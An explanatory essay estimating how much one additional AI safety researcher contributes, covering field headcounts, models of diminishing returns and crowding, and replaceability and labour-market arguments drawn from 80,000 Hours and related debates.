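# How much one more AI safety researcher adds: replaceability, timing and team size in a growing field

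## What one more researcher adds, and how large AI safety is

AI safety research is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The technical side includes training models to behave as their developers intend, interpretability (working out how a model works internally) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities). The non-technical side deals with law, policy and the conduct of AI companies. Perhaps thirty people did this research in 2015, and between several hundred and a few thousand do it today, depending on who counts as a safety researcher. How much one more person adds to a field growing this fast matters to people choosing a career and to the funders who pay to train them.

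An engineer with a job offer from a safety organisation wants to know what changes if she accepts. The average contribution, which is everything the field achieves in a year divided by the number of people in it, is a poor guide to what she would add. It includes the work of people who joined when the field was tiny and nobody had worked on the best problems.

She needs to know the marginal contribution, which is the change in what the field achieves when one person joins and everything else adjusts. This can differ greatly from the average contribution, as an invented example shows. Suppose 600 people produce 600 units of useful research a year, an average of 1 each. She would produce 0.4 units, because her colleagues have already taken the most promising problems. If she declines, the organisation hires its runner-up, who would produce 0.3. The field therefore gains 0.1 units from her acceptance,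 plus whatever safety work the runner-up does elsewhere.

A researcher's counterfactual contribution is the total difference between what happens if she joins the field and what would have happened if she had not. This includes effects outside the field, so it subtracts any good she would have done in the job she gave up.

The average can also understate what one more researcher adds. An organisation with money and eager junior staff, but nobody to supervise them, may gain several people's output from one experienced hire.

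An estimate of what a newcomer adds therefore has five parts:

- How good the person is at the work, compared with a typical researcher.
- What share of the work nobody else would have done. The reverse of this is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work.
- How far returns have fallen as the field has grown, so that the next researcher adds less than the average one.
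- When the work happens, since research that arrives too late to influence anything is worth little.
- What the newcomer does to colleagues' output, by helping them or by taking up their time.

The first four parts roughly multiply, and the last is added. For example, a researcher might be twice as productive as the average and do work of which 30% would otherwise go undone. If the next person in her field adds half as much as the average person, and her research comes at a date when it is worth 80% of what it would be worth today, she contributes 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 of an average researcher-year. If supervising her takes 0.1 of a researcher-year from her colleagues, that leaves 0.14. These figures are also invented, and the parts aren't fully independent, since someone twice as good as the average is probably harder to replace than the 30% implies.

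What one more researcher adds depends partly on the field's size, which affects how far returns have fallen, and on its growth rate, which affects how many people will soon be available to do the same work. The number of AI safety researchers is much less certain than the commonly cited figures suggest.

### The September 2025 headcount

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, is the most detailed public count. It lists organisations and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. The first version had about 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs. After readers commented, the author revised the count to 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. For 2022, the same author estimated about 300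 technical and 100 non-technical.

On those figures, the technical field doubled in three years, or grew about 26% a year. The post's growth rate is lower, at 21%, because it comes from an exponential curve fitted to every year from 2010 to 2025. At 21%, the field doubles roughly every three and a half years.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compiled its list of organisations using web searches, an AI research tool and data from a training programme called MATS. For each organisation, the author checked the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then settled on a number that the analysis describes as "an intuitive guess". The author did not systematically ask the organisations themselves.

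The growth estimate is less reliable than the current headcount. The author had no staff numbers for earlier years, so the model assumes that every organisation has always had its present size. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, in every year since the company was founded in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 estimated that there were at most 30 people that year, against roughly 50 in the model, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Overstating the early numbers makes growth look slower than it was. The 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding. It gave a growth rate of 28% a year, which its author repeated in a 2024 forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

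By contrast, a good part of the apparent fivefold rise in non-technical staff comes from a longer list of organisations. The 2025 table includes thirteen organisations that existed by 2022 but are not named in that year's list, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. These thirteen account for 128 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table.

Readers found other faults, and they don't all point the same way:

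- One organisation, Apart Research, appeared twice in the first version, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The corrected table has it once, with 30.
- A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, put its technical staff at about 18. The table has 10.
- A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, down for 25 non-technical FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the risks in question.
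- DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people according to one commenter, against 30 in the table.

The list's omissions are a bigger problem. It includes only people at organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety or that the author could recognise as doing it. A university researcher who spends half her time on alignment methods but calls herself a language-model researcher is not counted. In the 2024 thread, the author already suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the organisations on the list. The only Chinese entry on the technical side is a group of ten people at Peking University.

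One reader tried to estimate the omissions. The author's figures for past years had risen with each revision, as if the author kept finding people who had been working on safety for years. If that pattern holds, the reader argued, the true present count is 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the change of growth model raised the early figures without anyone new being found. Still, the list had also grown, and some undercount seems very likely.

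### Newer and wider counts

Nobody seems to have published a full headcount since. If the 604 technical FTEs grew by 21%, there would be about 730 by September 2026, but this is only a rough extrapolation.

A newer count, covering only the largest AI companies, suggests that the 2025 table greatly undercounts their safety staff. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, after the companies declined to give figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Anthropic had 119 of them. The 2025 table lists 40 technical FTEs at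 Anthropic, and 85 at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

Much of that gap probably comes from differing definitions. Glass.ai included people who keep products secure, people who try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, temporary fellows and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). Few of these would count as researchers on catastrophic risk. Even so, the three companies that responded called the estimates too low. Anthropic objected that all its main teams do safety work. If so, any headcount of safety staff is somewhat arbitrary.

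In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours cites the 2025 total of 1,100 but suggests that this is an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, though it gives no table to support this figure and notes that not all of them work on AI systems that seek power.

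Counting papers avoids having to decide who is a safety researcher, but it still requires deciding which papers are about safety. A 2026 tally used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. There were nine in 2019, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count is already 999, with NeurIPS still to come. That is 8.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML this year, compared with 0.3% at all three conferences in 2019.

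Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while the technical headcount doubled. Most of the new papers probably come from people the headcount never included, since safety staff are unlikely to have become seven or eight times as productive in three years. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one, or about 16%. The search for such links misses perhaps a tenth of them, far too few to change this conclusion.

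Some of the rise may also come from researchers describing work as safety that they would once have called robustness. The classifier did not assess how much a paper bears on catastrophic risk, and a quarter of the papers it counted are on adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), much of which ordinary product security would require anyway. Conference proceedings also leave out the preprints, reports and blog posts in which much safety work appears. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, yet the 2025 table lists ten FTEs in that area at Redwood Research alone.

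### How the choice of count changes an estimate

Some people in the field define it much more narrowly than any of these counts do. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) point out that much of the safety community does indirect work, such as capability evaluations, control, policy and demonstrations, rather than trying to give advanced systems the right goals. They don't say this is a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. But an engineer who joins an alignment team would be one of very few people in the field by their definition, and one of thousands by 80,000 Hours' definition.

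This difference directly affects the estimate of what one more researcher adds, because in one common model of falling returns, the next person's contribution is proportional to one divided by the number of people already in the field. The table applies this model to several boundaries of the field. The first two rows are sums of categories in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and 3,000 is used for "a few thousand".

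| Who counts as the field | People | One more person, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-foundations groups (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 8 | 12.5% |
| Evaluation organisations | 100 | 1% |
| All technical safety staff | 604 | 0.17% |
| Technical and non-technical staff | 1,104 | 0.09% |
| Everyone working on major AI risks | 3,000 | 0.03% |

Using 80,000 Hours' figure instead of the 2025 total cuts the newcomer's share by a factor of nearly three. Dividing by the technical staff alone gives a share five times as high as dividing by 3,000. The top rows are a little artificial because each organisation gets a single category (all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability), but someone choosing between specialities does face differences of roughly this kind.

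Joining the smallest group does not necessarily do the most good. The 12.5% share applies only to what agent foundations will achieve, which may be a small part of what the whole field achieves. The benefit and the headcount have to cover the same people. Dividing the good that everyone working on AI risk might do by the 604 people listed in a table would inflate the estimate, because that good includes the work of academics and company engineers whom no list contains.

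The field's growth rate is also uncertain. At 21% a year, the field will be 2.6 times its present size in five years, about when a student now starting a doctorate will finish. At 28%, it will be 3.4 times its present size, or about a third larger than at the slower rate. How much these differences matter depends on how steeply the returns to adding researchers fall. If returns did not fall at all, headcount would not matter, because the 3,001st researcher would add as much as the 605th.

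## How much the next researcher adds as a field grows

Returns in research usually fall, for two reasons. The first is depletion, which depends on all the work a field has ever done. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems early, so later results take more work. The second is crowding, which depends on how many people are working now, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts.

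### Problems of unknown difficulty

Someone who has proofread a few pages can say roughly how long a whole book will take, but nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build a fusion reactor or describe human values precisely. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a way to quantify such problems.

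He treats a problem as having a fixed difficulty. That much work solves it completely, and any less achieves nothing. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude has little reason to think the difficulty lies between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years rather than between 2,000 and 4,000. So she spreads her belief evenly over doublings, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest y. The chance that z researcher-years are enough is then

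ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, which is what "logarithmic returns" means. The chance that one particular researcher-year is the decisive one is the slope of the curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)). It is inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

If z researcher-years have not solved a problem, its difficulty must be greater than z, and the next researcher-year's chance of solving it becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). Suppose a field has spent 3,250 researcher-years on a problem that might need up to 100 times as many. The next researcher-year has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of solving it. If another 3,250 pass without success, the chance drops to about 1 in 25,000. This is a little more than half the earlier chance, because ruling out the lower difficulties makes each remaining one more likely.

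The guess about y has a fairly small effect. Raising the upper limit from 100 times the present effort to 1,000 times lowers the chance by only a third. The probability that the problem is soluble at all can matter much more, because it multiplies the whole figure.

AI safety is more like a collection of problems than a single one. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt shows that a whole field can follow the same logarithmic curve. Imagine ten problems that take 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten solutions take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort yields roughly the same benefit.

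This requires that difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that benefits are unrelated to difficulty, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. If one does, the single-problem version is the better model, and its expected returns are also logarithmic.

The result also depends somewhat on how people choose problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which researchers work on all of them at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would give a factor of 2. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspected that the slower fall with 100 problems was an artefact of the model, in which effort concentrates on fewer and fewer open problems, while real fields tend to gain questions as they grow.

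If effort grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady rate, and there is some evidence that this happens in real fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow this pattern, as Cotton-Barratt reports in *The law of logarithmic returns*. The rate of new drug approvals in the United States has also stayed roughly constant while research spending rose exponentially, though the depletion of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

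### Crowding, and how well anyone has measured it

The usual formula for crowding comes from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, revised an earlier model to fit the growth records of industrialised economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his research production function in a form equivalent to

growth rate of A = θ × N^λ / A^β.

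A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers (or another measure of research effort) and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes. It reflects two opposing effects described in *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004). Past discoveries help today's researchers, but researchers find the obvious ideas first, which leaves the harder ones.

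The exponent λ measures crowding. Over a short period A hardly changes, so a field's output is proportional to N^λ. The next researcher's contribution is the slope of this curve, which is λ times the average contribution per researcher. If λ is 0.5, the next researcher adds half as much as the average one, and doubling the staff raises output by 41%. If λ is 0.2, the next researcher adds a fifth as much, and doubling the staff raises output by 15%. There is no crowding when λ is 1, and people make each other more productive when it is above 1.

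Jones's formula also produces the logarithmic curve. When λ = 1 and β is positive, A^β eventually rises in proportion to the research stock, which is the total number of researcher-years the field has put in so far. Each doubling of the stock then raises A by the same percentage.

Published estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020) statistically pooled estimates from the literature in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists results from seven older studies. Erdil and colleagues made their own estimates.

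| Source | What it covers | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves | Many published estimates | About 0.2 on average |
| *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | Seven studies, mostly of the United States and other rich countries | 0.10 to 0.85 |
| Erdil and colleagues | US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.33 (standard error 0.82) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, a chess program | 0.39 (standard error 0.08) |
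| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.41 (90% interval 0.29 to 6.02) |

The US productivity estimate is nearly uninformative on its own. Research effort and productivity both rose steadily for 67 years, with a correlation of 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 observations are about as informative as three. They could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. The computer-vision estimate is based on a single figure for the rate of progress and their initial assumptions.

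The Stockfish data give a much more precise estimate because effort on the project rose and fell instead of moving in step with progress. But that effort is measured in tests run per day, which is different from the number of people working on it.

The pooled average of 0.2 also has problems. Sequeira and Neves found some publication bias, and estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour, as a headcount does. None of these figures comes from a small, young research field. For AI safety, anything from 0.2 to 1 seems defensible, so this year's marginal contribution could be anywhere from a fifth of the average to the full average.

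### What future entrants do to the value of today's work

If one researcher doesn't solve a problem, someone else may solve it later. For a problem like fusion, an extra researcher mainly makes the solution come sooner. Cotton-Barratt therefore values extra spending by how much sooner the benefits begin. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is today. On these assumptions, an extra dollar produces roughly $22 of benefit.

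AI safety research has a deadline, after which further work by humans can no longer affect the outcome. A solution found later is no help, even if it was certain to be found eventually. So only the research accumulated by the deadline counts.

If each doubling of the final stock of researcher-years, S, lowers the probability of catastrophe by b, the total reduction is b × log₂ S plus a constant. The slope of that curve is b / (S × ln 2), so one more researcher-year lowers the probability by about 1.44 × b / S.

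S includes the work of everyone who joins before the deadline, so future entrants lower the value of work done today. If today's researcher left a problem alone, one of them might pick it up. With a fixed deadline, a year of work adds the same amount to S whether it is done now or later. But the deadline is unknown, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives this uncertainty as one reason to prefer early work.

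The technical headcount in the first version of the 2025 count was 620. If the field has always grown by 21% a year, its past effort comes to 620 / ln 1.21, or about 3,250 researcher-years. If that growth continues until a deadline five years away, headcount and total effort both grow by a factor of 1.21⁵ ≈ 2.59, and total effort reaches about 8,400 researcher-years. One person who works all five years adds 5 researcher-years, or about 0.06% of that total.

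If hiring instead stops today and staff numbers stay level, the final stock is 3,250 + 5 × 620 = 6,350, and the same five years add about 0.08%. Expected growth therefore reduces the value of her work by a quarter.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the stock lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Adding 0.06% to the stock is about 0.0009 of a doubling, so her five years lower the probability by about 9 in a million.

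In the same example, the field's roughly 680 researcher-years this year will raise its stock by 21%, which is 0.275 of a doubling, or about 0.0004 of a doubling per researcher-year. One extra researcher-year adds only 0.00017 of a doubling to the final stock. An engineer who divided this year's progress by the number of people making it would therefore estimate her own contribution at more than double its actual size, even if she were as able as her colleagues.

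The growth rate makes little difference. At 28% a year the final stock would be about 8,600 instead of 8,400, because a field that reached 620 people faster must have done less work in the past. A later deadline matters more. If the deadline were ten years away and growth were still 21%, someone who worked all ten years would add less than 0.05%.

Crowding would lower all of these figures. With λ = 0.5, and the risk reduction per doubling adjusted to match the same past rate of progress, her five years would reduce risk about as much as a 0.04% addition would in the example without crowding. With λ = 0.2, they would reduce it less than a 0.02% addition would.

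### Why returns might rise, or fall faster

Assuming logarithmic returns may be too pessimistic for a field as young as AI safety. In a study that Cotton-Barratt cites, Roland Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic relationship between the number of first-rate contributors and the total number of contributors in mature fields, but a square-root relationship in new ones. With square-root returns, the value of the next researcher-year falls more slowly, so growth over the five years in the example would reduce the value of her work by 13% instead of 25%. This is weak evidence because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, the number of first-rate contributors is a questionable measure of progress.

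Returns can even rise for a while. A speciality with two researchers may have nobody to check their results or train a third, so the next few people could add more than the first two did. Thresholds have a similar effect. If a method needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine engineering before it works, the first 500 achieve nothing unless at least another 500 follow.

Work that needs several specialities is probably the most important case for AI safety. Suppose a model is safe to deploy only if interpretability, evaluations and control all succeed. Each has a 10% chance of success at first and gains ten percentage points whenever effort on it doubles. If the three chances are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.1% at first, 0.8% after effort on each doubles once and 21.6% after it doubles five times.

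In this invented example, the first doubling adds 0.7 percentage points per unit of effort, where a unit is the amount each speciality started with. The second doubling adds 0.95 points per unit, and the fifth still adds 0.57. Each speciality on its own has logarithmic returns, so a unit in the fifth doubling would be worth a sixteenth of a unit in the first. But because the three specialities depend on each other, the value of more effort hardly falls while the field grows 32-fold. This requires all three to grow together, and adding people to only one would still bring logarithmic returns.

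But returns may also fall faster than the logarithmic curve predicts. The derivation for a whole field assumes that easy problems are no more valuable than hard ones. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the simplest breakthroughs are sometimes also the biggest, in which case early researchers account for most of the benefit. He also expects lower returns near the end of a field's life, when few problems remain.

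The most able people may also join first. Headcount then grows faster than total talent, and the marginal researcher is less productive than the average one. Erdil and colleagues mention this possibility as a source of error in estimates like theirs. An estimate of λ that comes from headcounts may already include falling ability. If the engineer with the job offer applies that estimate and then also marks herself down for being less able than earlier recruits, she may count the same effect twice.

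### What data could settle it

The competing curves imply different patterns of progress in a field that grows exponentially. With no diminishing returns, progress speeds up in line with headcount. With logarithmic returns, progress is steady, and if returns diminish faster than that, progress slows. With a threshold, the field would make very little progress for years and then a sudden gain.

Telling these apart requires a measure of progress. Medicine at least has life expectancy. Cotton-Barratt supposes that medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life every decade, or about 14 months per doubling of effort. AI safety has no equivalent, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe.

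Paper counts are a poor guide to how much each new researcher adds. Safety papers rose fifteenfold while the listed staff doubled, which taken at face value gives λ ≈ 4, meaning that each new researcher added four times the average. But the headcount probably missed most of the people who wrote those papers, and Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow and broad measures of effort can grow at very different rates in new fields.

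Even a good measure of progress would not distinguish crowding from depletion while headcount rises smoothly, but a sudden drop in headcount would make it possible to tell them apart. The remaining researchers would each become more productive if crowding had been slowing them, because fewer colleagues would be duplicating their work, but not if depletion were the only cause, because the easy problems would still be gone.

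The change would also need a cause outside the research, such as a new visa rule or the collapse of a funder, because organisations often hire when a line of work looks promising. Staff numbers and progress then rise together, even if the extra staff contribute nothing.

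## Who would have done the work otherwise

An engineer who takes a safety job may only be taking the runner-up's place. People who choose careers for the good they can do have argued for more than a decade about how much to reduce their estimates of a job's impact for this reason.

### The surgeon, the critics and the retreat

When 80,000 Hours started in 2012, one of its main ideas was that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives. If she had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, and many of her patients would have lived anyway.

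The charity used this mainly to argue for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Someone else will do the charity job that an altruist turns down, but whoever would otherwise have had the altruist's job in finance would probably have kept the money. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gave an academic version of the argument and answered the objection that some lucrative careers do harm.

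Some people drew the much stronger conclusion that if someone else would do the job anyway, taking a harmful job does no harm and taking a useful one does no good.

Ben Kuhn objected in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms don't have a fixed number of posts. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, hired everyone it could find who was good enough, so a new hire took nobody's place. He argued that even in an ordinary labour market, an extra applicant leads to some extra employment. Hiring is also so opaque that outsiders can rarely work out what would have happened without them.

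Paul Christiano, who had written an analysis of replaceability in 2013, replied in the comments. He agreed that many uses of the argument made people's reasoning worse. But he didn't accept that ignorance about hiring was a reason to assume that one more person taking a job means one more person doing that work. He argued that someone who knows little about a particular market should default to the standard economic estimate, which is usually between no extra jobs and one.

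Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, also commented that the charity had never claimed a replaceable worker's direct effect was zero. In his 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he conceded that the charity had sometimes suggested something close to that, and apologised for possibly discouraging people from jobs in high-impact organisations, including his own.

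Todd still thought the basic argument was sound. It shows that the surgeon's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large benefit is still large. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. Its first choice is probably better than the next candidate, who can do something useful elsewhere if he isn't needed. On harmful jobs, Todd added that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

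### Three answers for the same hire

Suppose the engineer's work in the post would be worth 1.0 a year and the runner-up's would be worth 0.9. If she declines, there is a 70% chance that the organisation appoints him and a 30% chance that the post stays empty. Whenever he doesn't get the post, he does other work worth 0.3.

The simplest view gives her full credit for what she does in the job, which is 1.0.

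On a second view, she adds only the difference between her contribution and the runner-up's, which is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. This assumes that he would certainly have been appointed in her place, and it leaves out whatever he does instead of this job.

The full account adds up what both of them do in each case. If she accepts, she produces 1.0 and he produces 0.3 elsewhere, for a total of 1.3. If she declines, there is a 70% chance of 0.9 and a 30% chance of 0.3, which averages 0.72. The difference is 0.58. In general,

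contribution = v − p × (r − a),

where v is the value of her work in the post, p is the chance that the runner-up would have had it, r is the value of his work there and a is the value of what he does otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* goes through the same three steps with two imaginary people, Amy and Bob, and notes that people often make the deduction for Bob without adding back what he does when Amy frees him.

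She still has to subtract the value of what she would have done elsewhere. If that value is 0.4, accepting the offer adds only 0.18. If her alternative is another safety post that someone else also wants, she has to calculate the 0.4 in the same way.

The gap between the candidates may be larger than 0.1. In a 2020 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd said that the best candidate could plausibly achieve twice as much as the marginal one, even when hundreds have applied. If a few people are far better than the rest, the gaps are widest at the top. If the runner-up is worth 0.5, the second view gives 0.5 and the full account gives 0.86. But an offer only shows that the employer thought she was the best candidate. Interviews measure ability imperfectly, so the true gap is probably smaller than the one the employer saw.

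What the displaced candidate does next depends largely on his values. If he cares about the same problem and finds work worth 0.8, her contribution rises to 0.93. If he takes a job with no bearing on the problem, it falls to 0.37. If he joins a company and makes the problem worse, say by 0.2, it falls to 0.23. This is why it is hard to displace someone completely from useful work in a community with shared aims. Todd pointed out that if another person would certainly have done her job, she certainly frees that person for something else by taking it.

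The runner-up may also displace someone in turn. The forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The runner-up goes to a second charity, and the developer he displaces there goes to a third, which would otherwise have hired someone not quite qualified. Suppose the four developers are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each charity has one equally useful post. The charities get 2.7 in total with the first developer and 2.4 without her, so she adds 0.3, although she is only 0.1 better than the runner-up. When posts are fixed in number and equally useful, her contribution to the work done in them is the gap between her and the person left without a post.

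The chain ends if the runner-up has no other good job to take. Arden Koehler suggested to Todd in an interview that if a field has only a hundred good posts, the person who misses the hundredth has not been freed to do much. Todd agreed that this makes people more replaceable. He thought the displaced candidate could at least earn money and donate some of it, but that may be worth far less than the post.

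### How many jobs one more applicant creates

The chance that a particular runner-up would have been appointed is hard to guess. Economists can instead estimate the average effect of one more worker across a whole labour market, using two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase posts when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage of workers who leave for other work when pay falls by 1%. Both are positive here.

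Suppose a field employs L people and one more person becomes willing to work in it at the current rate of pay. There is now one more worker than there are posts, so pay falls slightly. If it falls by a fraction f, employers create L × e_d × f posts and L × e_s × f people leave. Pay stops falling when the two add up to the one extra person:

L × f × (e_d + e_s) = 1.

The number of extra jobs is therefore

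e_d / (e_d + e_s).

In a field of 1,000 people with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3, one more person joining lowers pay by 0.025%. On average, employers create a quarter of a post and three-quarters of a person leaves. Most new applicants don't change the number of posts, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a whole post. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* defends the use of such fractions on the grounds that if 1,000 extra workers would change employment, each of them has on average a thousandth of that effect.

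The result depends on what limits the number of jobs. The table shows the result for workers who are reluctant to leave the field and for those who leave easily.

| What limits the number of posts | Demand elasticity | Extra jobs if supply elasticity is 0.5 | Extra jobs if supply elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed payroll, with pay free to fall | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
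| A shortage of suitable people | 10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Aspiring British barristers compete for a nearly fixed number of training places, so one more applicant hardly changes how many people train. Likewise, an extra applicant to a research fellowship with twenty places may be better than the person she displaces, but she doesn't increase the number of fellows.

An organisation limited by funding has a demand elasticity of 1 because it can hire 1% more people if each costs 1% less. An extra applicant increases hiring in this way only if pay falls. If the payroll and salary scale are both fixed, the organisation can afford a fixed number of people, and an extra applicant again adds no one. The formula also leaves out the possibility that funders will give more when they see strong applicants go unhired.

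When hiring is limited by the number of suitable people, an employer takes everyone above its bar. Kuhn described this threshold hiring at Jane Street, and 80,000 Hours gives the charity evaluator GiveWell as another example. An extra suitable person therefore adds almost one full job. Christiano doubted that this holds for long, because employers choose where to set the bar. As the number of able people in a sector grows, its firms can gradually raise their standards and turn away people they would once have hired.

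But the hiring bar may take years to move in a field that is growing quickly. Todd gave the example of a start-up that could eventually employ 1,000 people but has only 50. It may hire every suitable person it can find for several years, which is as long as many people stay in a job. He supposed that managers' time would limit how fast such a firm could hire. If so, each new employee takes up time a manager could have spent on another, and the job looks more like one of a fixed number of places. AI safety organisations could easily be in this position, but hiring data are needed to tell whether they are short of applicants or of managers.

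Nobody has measured these elasticities for AI safety, and estimates for much larger occupations vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites one study that estimated the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that estimated it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, a supply elasticity of 3.8 would give 0.21 extra jobs, while a supply elasticity of 0.1 would give 0.91.

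The charity guessed that the answer for charity jobs is between 0.5 and 1, because people who badly want to do such work don't leave when pay falls a little. It expected less than 0.5 in banking and consultancy, where people move easily between industries. Todd's comment on Kuhn's essay gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. By 2020 he was guessing an average of 0.5, which Koehler said sounded "suspiciously convenient". Todd thought the exact figure mattered less to a career choice than how good the organisation is or how well the person fits the job, since those can change the result by much more than a factor of two.

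The formula counts jobs and treats all workers as equally able. Under that assumption, its result corresponds to 1 − p in the earlier calculation, so a 70% chance of replacement is the same as 0.3 extra jobs. An estimate should use either the formula or 1 − p, because using both would deduct for the same runner-up twice, and any deduction for falling returns is separate.

### Why founders are different

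Someone who starts an organisation has no runner-up in the ordinary sense. If she doesn't start it, its posts don't exist. In the labour-market model she adds to the demand for workers instead of the supply, and the same algebra gives the effect of one extra post at the current rate of pay as

e_s / (e_d + e_s).

The effects of an extra post and an extra worker on the total number of jobs add up to 1. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3, an extra worker adds a quarter of a job and an extra post adds three-quarters. New posts are therefore worth most where many good applicants compete for a few places. Where suitable people are scarce, a founder mostly hires staff away from other organisations.

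She also uses money that might have paid for something else. Suppose she does work worth 1.0 and her three employees do work worth 0.9 each, for a total of 3.7. The employees would otherwise have done work worth 0.3 each, or 0.9 in total, and the grant would have paid for other research worth 1.0. The organisation then adds 3.7 − 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.8, before subtracting the work she would otherwise have done. That is more than three times the 0.58 for the hire, but only about half of the organisation's total output.

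If someone else would have founded a similar organisation two years later, most of the difference the founder makes lasts only two years. Similarly, 80,000 Hours typically treats the career changes it prompts as happening one to three years earlier than they otherwise would have.

An employee can sometimes create a new job too. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that someone who has worked in a policy area for years can often argue for a new piece of work and then do it. It also points to jobs that other people can't or won't take, such as work that needs a rare skill or a security clearance during an emergency. But it warns that a job nobody wants may be empty for a good reason, such as harm to people's health.

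### When several people are each necessary

A research project may need an engineer, a supervisor and a funder, and fail if any one of them withdraws. Each can truthfully say that there would have been no result without them. If the result is worth 1.0, each has a counterfactual contribution of 1.0, and the three contributions add up to 3.0.

Two groups can each claim full credit for the same result without contradiction, as 80,000 Hours points out, but this can mislead funders. In its hypothetical example, GiveWell's research and another group's publicity together raise $10, and neither would have raised anything alone. Each group spends $6 and claims the whole $10. Both look worth funding, yet donors have paid $12 to raise $10. 80,000 Hours advises evaluating the two as one organisation whenever each one's work depends on the other's.

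Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than a field's total output. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so on a simple view neither made any difference, because the other would have invented it anyway. If crowding means that the next researcher adds half as much as the average one, the counterfactual contributions of everyone in the field sum to about half of its output.

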